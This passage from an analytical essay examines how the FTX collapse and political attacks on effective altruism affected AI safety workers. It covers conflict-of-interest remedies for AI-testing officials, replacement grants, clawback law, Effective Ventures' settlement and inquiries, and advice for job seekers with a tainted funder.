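Defenders of hiring from the AI companies reply that governments already know how to handle such conflicts. A federal statute makes it a crime for officials to work on matters that directly affect their own finances, unless they have a waiver or an exemption applies. Officials can also remove the conflict by selling the asset that creates it. A separate regulation usually keeps new officials out of matters involving an employer they left within the past year, unless their agency authorises them to take part.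 These rules also apply to former employees of banks, drug companies and arms manufacturers, and agencies keep hiring from all three.

Selling shares works well because it completely removes the financial incentive. Suppose an official owns $2 million of shares in an AI company, and publishing a bad test result would cut the company's value by 1%. Publishing would cost the official $20,000, but nothing if the official had already sold the shares. Anthropic was still a private company in April 2026, so a former employee might have had trouble finding a buyer quickly and might have had to give the shares up.

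Other ties are harder to remove, and the remedies leave more behind.

| Tie | What the official could gain or lose | Remedy without exclusion | What remains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shares in an AI company | Money, if a test result moves the price | Sell the shares | Very little |
| Recent job at the company | Friendships with its staff | Stand aside from its tests for a set time | The friendships |
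| Hope of a future job there | A better chance of an offer | A waiting period after leaving government | Fewer applicants, if the wait is long |
| Grant from a donor with ties to the company | Renewal of the grant | Disclose it and have a second team repeat the test | Dependence on the donor |
| Past membership of a movement | Nothing specific | Judge the work | Disagreement about beliefs |

The last row covers most of what the September campaign was about. Believing that advanced AI could be catastrophic may influence an official's work, and so may believing that regulation is the greater danger. A president may choose senior officials who share the administration's views, so it is legitimate to pass over a candidate for director because of such beliefs. They are a poor reason to reject someone whose job is to measure whether a model can help with a cyberattack, as long as other people can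 repeat the measurement.

Duncan's essay also calls for independent replication, along with compulsory declarations of interests and outside supervision. Replication addresses bias that declarations can't reveal, including bias that evaluators don't know they have. It requires published results, so the centre's decision to stop publishing is a serious loss. Sceptics who distrusted a former Anthropic employee could once look for signs of favouritism in the centre's reports, but now they have only the employee's CV to judge by. Publication would also help with the opposite fear, which some critics expressed to the Associated Press, that the White House might soften findings to please the industry.

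Recusal is least convincing for the director. If CAISI divided its tests evenly among five companies, a director recused from Anthropic's tests would miss a fifth of the total, as well as every report that compared Anthropic's models with a competitor's. A deputy could sign those reports, but in an office of ten people the deputy works closely with the director and depends on the director for promotion. A junior evaluator with the same history could test other companies' models for a year.

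One can reasonably argue that nobody should go straight from an AI company to running the office that tests it. A rule requiring a one-year wait would have kept Burns out in April 2026. It would also have applied to candidates from OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Burns would have known about it before he accepted the post, and he could have applied again a year later.

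## What institutions have done to limit the damage

A waiting period like the one that would have delayed Burns deals only with conflicts of interest. When FTX collapsed, the people it had funded needed wages, legal advice and a way to show they had taken no part in the fraud. Funders and charities tried to provide all of these. Later, as effective altruism became a political target, some organisations and executives distanced themselves from the movement. The costs of these efforts are often recorded, but almost nobody has measured how they affected careers.

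### Replacement grants

Open Philanthropy was the obvious funder for FTX grantees to turn to, but it was cutting back too. In *Some comments on recent FTX-related events*, it announced a pause in most of its grants for long-term risks but promised to consider FTX grantees who worked in its focus areas. It then opened a short application form for them, described in *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees*. Staff would judge these projects by the usual standard, which they expected to rise, and warned that a sizeable fraction might not meet it. They would give some weight to the benefits of continuity. People who still had FTX money but wanted to set it aside for creditors could also apply.

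Open Philanthropy eventually recommended $753,162 to help individual grantees with career transitions. That figure leaves out its grants to affected organisations. If the average award was $25,000, or three months' pay at $100,000 a year, the money reached about 30 people. (The average is a guess.)

These grants addressed displacement but could do little about stigma, except perhaps by showing other funders that the largest one was willing to back someone with FTX on their CV. Nobody has published what became of the recipients, and a "career transition" can lead out of AI safety as well as back into it. Open Philanthropy is in the best position to find out because it knows whom it turned down. It could check how many applicants who narrowly succeeded still work in the field and compare them with those who narrowly failed.

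A reader of the announcement asked whether Open Philanthropy would promise to cover any clawbacks. Such a promise might have cost little and would have let grantees keep working without worry. A staff member replied that the funder didn't expect to offer one. Another commenter pointed out that a promise from a rich foundation to pay grantees' debts would give an estate good reason to sue people it otherwise had little reason to sue, such as graduate students with no savings.

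### Legal guidance on clawbacks

Within days of the bankruptcy, Open Philanthropy's managing counsel published *Thoughts on legal concerns surrounding the FTX situation* (2022), which distinguished two kinds of claim an estate can bring to recover payments. The estate can most easily pursue payments made in the 90 days before the bankruptcy, in this case since about 11 August 2022. For payments up to two years old, it generally has to argue that the debtor moved money to keep it from creditors. Those claims are harder to prove and tend to target large or irregular payments. A researcher whose grant arrived on 1 August was therefore in a better position than one whose grant arrived three weeks later.

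The counsel thought the estate would probably ask the more recent recipients to repay. One reader had understood from other lawyers that repayment claims were very unlikely to apply to Future Fund grantees. Another suggested that both could be right, because sending a demand letter costs almost nothing, even when the sender might lose in court.

FTX soon opened a process for returning money voluntarily. Grantees who used it needed a written release from further claims, or they risked having to pay twice. Advice like this was easy to give and probably saved some people from expensive mistakes, but it couldn't help worried grantees decide whether to keep spending their grants.

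Grantees got reassurance only much later. *Habryka's quick takes* drew attention to court papers from late 2023, and a commenter found a statement in them that suing many of the smaller recipients of passed-on grants would have been uneconomical. The deadline for filing claims under American law passed in November 2024. According to *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*, grantees should be safe if the estate hadn't filed a complaint against them and they hadn't signed an agreement extending the deadline. A grantee in New Zealand commented that the limit there was six years, but doubted that the estate's lawyers would pursue a small grant so far away.

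Employers can now be fairly confident that a former FTX grantee won't be sued over the money. Nobody could have assured them of that in the spring of 2023, when many grantees were looking for work.

### Giving the money back

Effective Ventures had more to lose than any individual grantee. It consisted of two charities, one British and one American, that were the legal home of about a dozen projects, including the Centre for Effective Altruism, 80,000 Hours and Longview Philanthropy. Its trustees included Nick Beckstead and William MacAskill of the Future Fund.

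Effective Ventures' *EV updates* (December 2023) confirms that the two charities paid the FTX estate $26,786,503, equal to everything they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. The British charity paid $4,246,503 of this, according to the Charity Commission's *Charity Inquiry* (2024). The American charity paid $22.54 million, according to the discussion of the court papers under Habryka's post, which is consistent with the announced total. In exchange, the estate gave up its claims to about $2.7 million that the American charity had received in 2018 and 2019.

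Effective Ventures' settlement protected jobs because donors could be sure that new gifts would pay for the projects and not for FTX's creditors. Effective Ventures paid for it with FTX's own money and with other funds whose original donor had agreed. The settlement may also have reduced the risk to an employer's reputation from hiring the charities' staff, since the employer could say that the 2022 money had been returned. But it was not evidence about who had known of the fraud, because guilty organisations also settle when their lawyers expect to lose.

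The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Paul Christiano founded, decided to return its FTX grant before anyone had forced it to. ARC's *Funding from FTX* (2022) says the $1.25 million "morally (if not legally)" belonged to FTX's customers or creditors. A 2024 update confirms that ARC returned the money to the estate, "less legal and administrative expenses".

ARC acknowledged that its decision was unusually easy because it had not spent most of the grant and other supporters were happy to cover the shortfall. Open Philanthropy's *Alignment Research Center* records a grant to ARC of exactly $1.25 million over two years, recommended in November 2022. Neither organisation describes this as a replacement for the FTX money, but it shows how much help ARC could count on. A student who had spent a summer grant on rent had no such backing. If employers come to expect repayment as a sign of good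 character, they will favour people who had savings or generous friends.

Institutions outside the field also returned money. ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, agreed in November 2023 to return a grant from the Bankman-Fried family's foundation. According to Blockworks' *Stanford University to return FTX donations worth $5.5M*, Stanford pledged to return its gifts after FTX's estate sued Bankman-Fried's parents, one of whom had long taught there. Once a university and a newsroom had agreed to return money, a grantee could more easily argue that taking FTX's money had been an ordinary mistake.

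### Inquiries, published and unpublished

Effective Ventures also hired the law firm Mintz to investigate its relationship with FTX. Mintz conducted dozens of interviews, reviewed tens of thousands of messages and documents, and finished in September 2023. It found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures, including employees, project leaders and trustees, had known about the fraud. *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures* (Robinson, 2024) reports that legal fees for the investigation and related work came to more than $750,000, excluding the charities' own staff time.

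This finding addresses doubt about guilt more directly than any other measure after FTX. It covers every employee, so even junior staff can cite it. But Effective Ventures published only the conclusion. It argued that publishing the details could expose people who had spoken in confidence and could waive legal privilege, which protects communications with lawyers from disclosure to an opponent. Employers therefore cannot check what Mintz asked or whether it looked into a particular person.

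Rebecca Kagan resigned from the American charity's board in 2023 over its handling of FTX and the conduct of the movement's leaders. In *Quick Update on Leaving the Board of EV*, Kagan (2024) objected that the investigation was narrow and focused mainly on the charities' legal exposure. She wrote that some leaders had ignored warning signs about Bankman-Fried and promoted him, and she called for an outside inquiry with public results.

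Robinson, who ran the American charity from January 2023, doubts that such an inquiry would succeed. Witnesses with something new to say would want anonymity, but an anonymous and vague report wouldn't convince sceptics. An investigator from inside the movement would lack credibility, and he thinks one from outside would struggle to understand it. Readers of Kagan's post disagreed about whether its findings would be useful. One argued that rumours are a hopeless way to catch fraud, so studying who heard which rumours about Bankman-Fried would teach the movement nothing useful. Another replied that leaders were still relying on rumours, and that a detailed account of how this had failed might persuade them to stop.

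A public inquiry would also help innocent affiliates, which this argument about fraud prevention leaves out. It would distinguish the many people who never received serious warnings from the few who did. At present, both groups have to rely on the same statement that nobody knew of the fraud. An inquiry would hurt the few who were warned, and some of them may have had sensible reasons for what they did.

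The Charity Commission, Britain's charity regulator, opened an inquiry into the British charity in December 2022 and published its findings in May 2024. It concluded that the trustees had acted quickly and diligently to protect the charity's money after FTX collapsed, and it found no evidence of unmanaged conflicts of interest over FTX's grants. It also criticised the charity for giving no formal training on conflicts and for not requiring new trustees to declare them until October 2022.

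In its response, Effective Ventures (2024) announced that the regulator had "found no wrongdoing", which summarizes the outcome fairly but omits the criticisms. An affiliate would do better to show employers the regulator's report, because a clearance that includes some criticism is more believable than a press release. However, the report covers only how the trustees ran one British charity. It does not cover most Future Fund grantees, who had no connection with Effective Ventures.

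The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had been more open about its gifts from Jeffrey Epstein, the financier who pleaded guilty to sex offences in 2008. Epstein gave the university $850,000 between 2002 and 2017, most of it to the MIT Media Lab. In January 2020 MIT published a report by the law firm Goodwin Procter that named three vice-presidents who had approved gifts despite knowing about his conviction. A former Media Lab student could use the report to show an employer who had made the decisions.

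MIT had less to lose by publishing its report than Effective Ventures did. Epstein's conviction had been public for years, and no bankrupt estate was looking for evidence to use against the university. Effective Ventures had a hidden fraud to investigate and faced an estate that was looking for such evidence. Innocent collaborators of fraudulent scientists lose citations, which suggests that publication doesn't fully protect bystanders. But MIT's report let outsiders check its reasoning, which they can't do with Mintz's unpublished findings.

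### The cost of silence

While Mintz was investigating, Effective Ventures required its people to get central approval for public statements about FTX. In November and December 2022, the rule covered every such statement. By February 2023, it covered only comments on the charities' relationship with FTX or their legal structure. Lawyers had warned that an adversary could exploit any inaccurate remark, and early on the charities weren't sure how much FTX money they held.

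The policy may have prevented lawsuits and larger settlements. Robinson remains unsure whether adopting it was a mistake, but he believes it "negatively affected many individuals affiliated with EV" and damaged trust in the movement's leaders. MacAskill tried several times to publish something but couldn't get the lawyers' approval. Some staff stayed quiet even after the rules loosened, because they were frightened or hadn't understood the change.

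Silence like this is hardest on junior staff. A job candidate who answers a question about FTX with "I can't discuss it" sounds as if they have something to hide, because the interviewer doesn't know that everyone at the candidate's organisation would give the same answer. Effective Ventures did prepare some approved wording. A dated letter for each employee, confirming their job and explaining that the restriction applied to all staff, would have taken little effort and given candidates something to show interviewers.

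### New boards, donor checks and separate charities

Both boards of Effective Ventures had replaced all their members by October 2024. Some trustees left because they were exhausted or couldn't take part in decisions about FTX. Others left over disagreements with the leadership, and one left after a complaint of sexual misconduct that had nothing to do with FTX. An employer who sees only that a trustee stepped down in 2023 can't tell which of these reasons applied. Replacing a whole board may reassure donors but make things harder for the people who leave.

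The charities also began to check the background of anyone likely to give more than $50,000, and they keep a list of people whose money they won't accept. Robinson admits that these checks would probably not have exposed FTX, since the screening tool relies mainly on existing legal cases and published reports. It would have flagged Epstein, whose conviction was on record before most of his gifts to MIT. MIT's later reforms included faculty guidelines on unacceptable donors and a process for reviewing doubtful gifts. Like the charities' checks, they protect future staff and grantees from donors who are already notorious, but probably not from those whose misconduct is still unknown.

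The largest change was to break up Effective Ventures. One project's decision to take a donor's money had exposed all the others to that donor's creditors, including projects that did not want to discuss FTX or be publicly associated with effective altruism. In December 2023 the charities announced that each project would become independent. Giving What We Can left in August 2024, and 80,000 Hours finished separating in May 2025 (80,000 Hours, 2025). The Centre for Effective Altruism's separation took longer than it had planned, and it was still part of Effective Ventures in early 2026.

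Separating the projects should reduce displacement, because a future lawsuit against one shouldn't use up the others' money. It is less clear whether it reduces stigma. The new boards of 80,000 Hours included the Centre for Effective Altruism's chief operating officer, Effective Ventures' general counsel, a senior programme associate at Open Philanthropy and an official from the UK's AI Security Institute. Their knowledge of the field is a good reason to appoint them, but a hostile reporter could still draw nearly the same connections as before.

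Each charity also has to pay for its own lawyers, accountants and managers. This may be harder for a small project to afford than a share of the old central office's costs.

### New names and public distance

Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in November 2025. *The Story Behind Our New Name* (Coefficient Giving, 2025) attributes the change to the organization's growing role as a funder and adviser working with many donors. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, said that a coefficient is a multiplier and that the word also suggests collaboration and efficiency. Coefficient Giving (2025) stressed that its mission would stay the same.

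Nothing in these explanations concerns stigma, and the name changed ten months before the Trump administration's campaign against effective altruism. There is no good evidence that a wish to leave old controversies behind played a part, though it may have. The new name does little to protect grantees, because anyone who searches for it will quickly find the old one. Someone whose CV lists an Open Philanthropy grant from 2023 now has to explain both names.

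Anthropic's leaders have distanced themselves from the movement instead, although Daniela Amodei's husband, Holden Karnofsky, is one of its leading proponents and works at the company, according to eNCA. The company's opponents still tried to make Dario Amodei the face of AI "doomerism", Curi and Caputo reported. Distancing may have worked better with customers or investors who had no fixed opinion, but nobody seems to have tested that.

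Critics of distancing object that it can look like concealment, particularly when the person still has friends, relatives or colleagues in the movement, and that it can confirm that the name is shameful. Suppose 100 people with respected jobs have ties to effective altruism and 80 of them stop mentioning it. Onlookers who judge the movement by its visible members now see 20 respectable people instead of 100, alongside the same number of convicted fraudsters. This makes life harder for those 20, even though each of the 80 may have made a sensible choice.

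The concealment objection is strongest when someone denies a tie that others can document. Someone who gave up on a movement in 2019 is entitled to say so, but it helps to be specific. "I signed the pledge at university and stopped paying in 2019" leaves a critic with nothing to uncover, while "I have nothing to do with effective altruism" could prompt someone to look for the pledge.

The Centre for Effective Altruism has chosen to be more open about effective altruism. In September 2026 the Trump administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy, according to *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026). Two months later Zachary Robinson, who now heads the centre, told AFP that he saw the scrutiny as a chance to open up, because people were curious. He conceded that some of the movement's ideas are strange enough that people can misunderstand them in good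 faith.

The Centre for Effective Altruism had been preparing for this since 2025. Its *Building sustainable momentum* (2026) describes a campaign of members' stories, a new website and more public speaking by the centre's leaders. It also describes trouble hiring for this work. The centre wanted to expand its communications team from one person to seven during 2025 but ended the year with three, after five hires and three departures. Damage to the movement's reputation made hiring harder because it made some potential recruits nervous.

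One applicant to the Centre for Effective Altruism had previously avoided any job that would put effective altruism on her CV. She changed her mind after reading an April Fools' post by a senior member of staff, which mocked people who share the movement's ideas but insist they are only "adjacent" to it. This is a rare documented case of someone avoiding jobs because of stigma and then reversing course, but it is a single anecdote from an organisation that wants the campaign to succeed, and the job was in effective altruism rather than AI safety. The centre says public opinion of the movement seems to have stabilised independently of its efforts.

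Being open about ties to effective altruism is riskier for some people than for others. An alignment researcher at a company full of effective altruists risks little by identifying as one, but a policy adviser who needs meetings with Republican staff could lose access. It would be unfair to call the adviser a coward for staying quiet.

### Advice to people with a tainted employer or funder

Groysberg and his colleagues noticed that some executives in their study had escaped the usual pay penalty. According to RealKM, these executives were open about their past and found respected allies to recommend them. They often accepted a sideways move or a pay cut to work for a company with an excellent reputation, which gave them time and a better story to tell.

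The advice makes psychological sense. Ethical Systems points to recency bias, the tendency to give too much weight to the latest information. Interviewers usually start with the most recent job, so a good job after the scandal makes the scandal less likely to come up first. But the advice comes from watching people who succeeded. Other executives may have been just as frank and had similar allies without escaping the penalty, and stronger candidates find it easier to attract prominent sponsors and offers from admired companies.

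In AI safety, a favourable reference from someone else FTX funded won't reassure a sceptic, however accurate it is. A professor, a former manager in industry or a civil servant would be a more useful sponsor, because they have no stake in defending the same circle. A "well-regarded employer" is also harder to identify than in business. Almost everyone would probably approve of a year at a university or a national standards body, but opinions of a year at Anthropic would be more divided.

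Career organisations have mostly helped people who lost jobs or funding find new work. After FTX collapsed, the effective altruism movement's job-matching service introduced grantees to employers, and 80,000 Hours offers a job board and one-to-one advice. These services are less able to vouch for people to employers outside the movement, since 80,000 Hours was part of Effective Ventures at the time of the collapse and had featured Bankman-Fried on its website.

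### A worked case

Suppose a donor gave a small non-profit $60,000 in March 2022 and was convicted of fraud the following year. The non-profit spent the money on the salary of one researcher, who built tests of whether AI models deceive their operators. She never met the donor. She now applies for an evaluation role at an organisation that tests models for a government institute. The case is invented, but a real applicant, non-profit or employer could produce each kind of document in it.

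| Employer's question | Applicant | Old organisation | New employer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| When did the link begin and end? | Contract and payslips | Letter confirming her dates and job title | Comparison with the dates of the fraud in the court record |
| Did she deal with the donor? | List of everyone who handled the grant | Application and board minutes showing who sought and approved the money | Notes of a call to the person who approved it |
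| Is her work reliable? | Code, data and results | Comments from reviewers at the time | Result of rerunning one of her tests |
| Could anyone reclaim the money? | Statement that she has received no legal claim | Settlement or written release | Copies on file |
| Does she have a conflict of interest now? | Declaration of shares, grants and close ties to AI companies | Statement of any money it still owes her | Record of which tests she must stay out of |
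| Will others object? | A referee from outside the donor's circle | Published findings of any inquiry | Note of what its main clients said when asked |

She should send the documents on dates and the grant with her application, and add two or three sentences of explanation. The rest can wait for an interview, because a thick file of unrequested evidence might make an innocent person look worried.

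The old organisation needs to word its letter exactly. An employer learns little from "We found no evidence of wrongdoing" unless the letter also says who looked and at what. "We read all correspondence about the grant and found none between her and the donor" is narrower and much more useful. She must not cite it to claim that an inquiry cleared her of everything. If the non-profit is about to close, it should write these letters for all its staff while it still has the records and the people who understand them.

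For its own checks, the employer could borrow from the process Robinson describes for choosing new Effective Ventures trustees after FTX. Candidates declared their conflicts of interest and anything in their past that might cause controversy. Effective Ventures then reviewed the candidates' social media and spoke to referees they named and former colleagues it chose itself. References the employer chooses are especially valuable because a candidate can't arrange them in advance. The employer should put every finalist through the same process, both for fairness and because the others may have problems the press never reported.

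An employer should also ask its clients what they think before assuming the worst. In the hiring model's example, an employer that feared a $25,000 reputational loss refused the candidate. If her documents cut the cost of the check from $10,000 to $2,000, and talking to the client, a government institute, lowers the feared loss to $15,000, checking and then hiring is worth $12,700.

No document can show that an evaluator never heard a rumour about the donor, but the employer can reasonably ask her what she knew, when she knew it and what she did about it. If she says that a colleague once joked about the donor's accounts and she thought nothing of it, the employer learns something about her judgement and her honesty.

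If the checks turn up nothing, the employer should give the candidate a signed note of what it examined and when. She should ask for the note before accepting the offer, because the employer may prefer to keep the result private.
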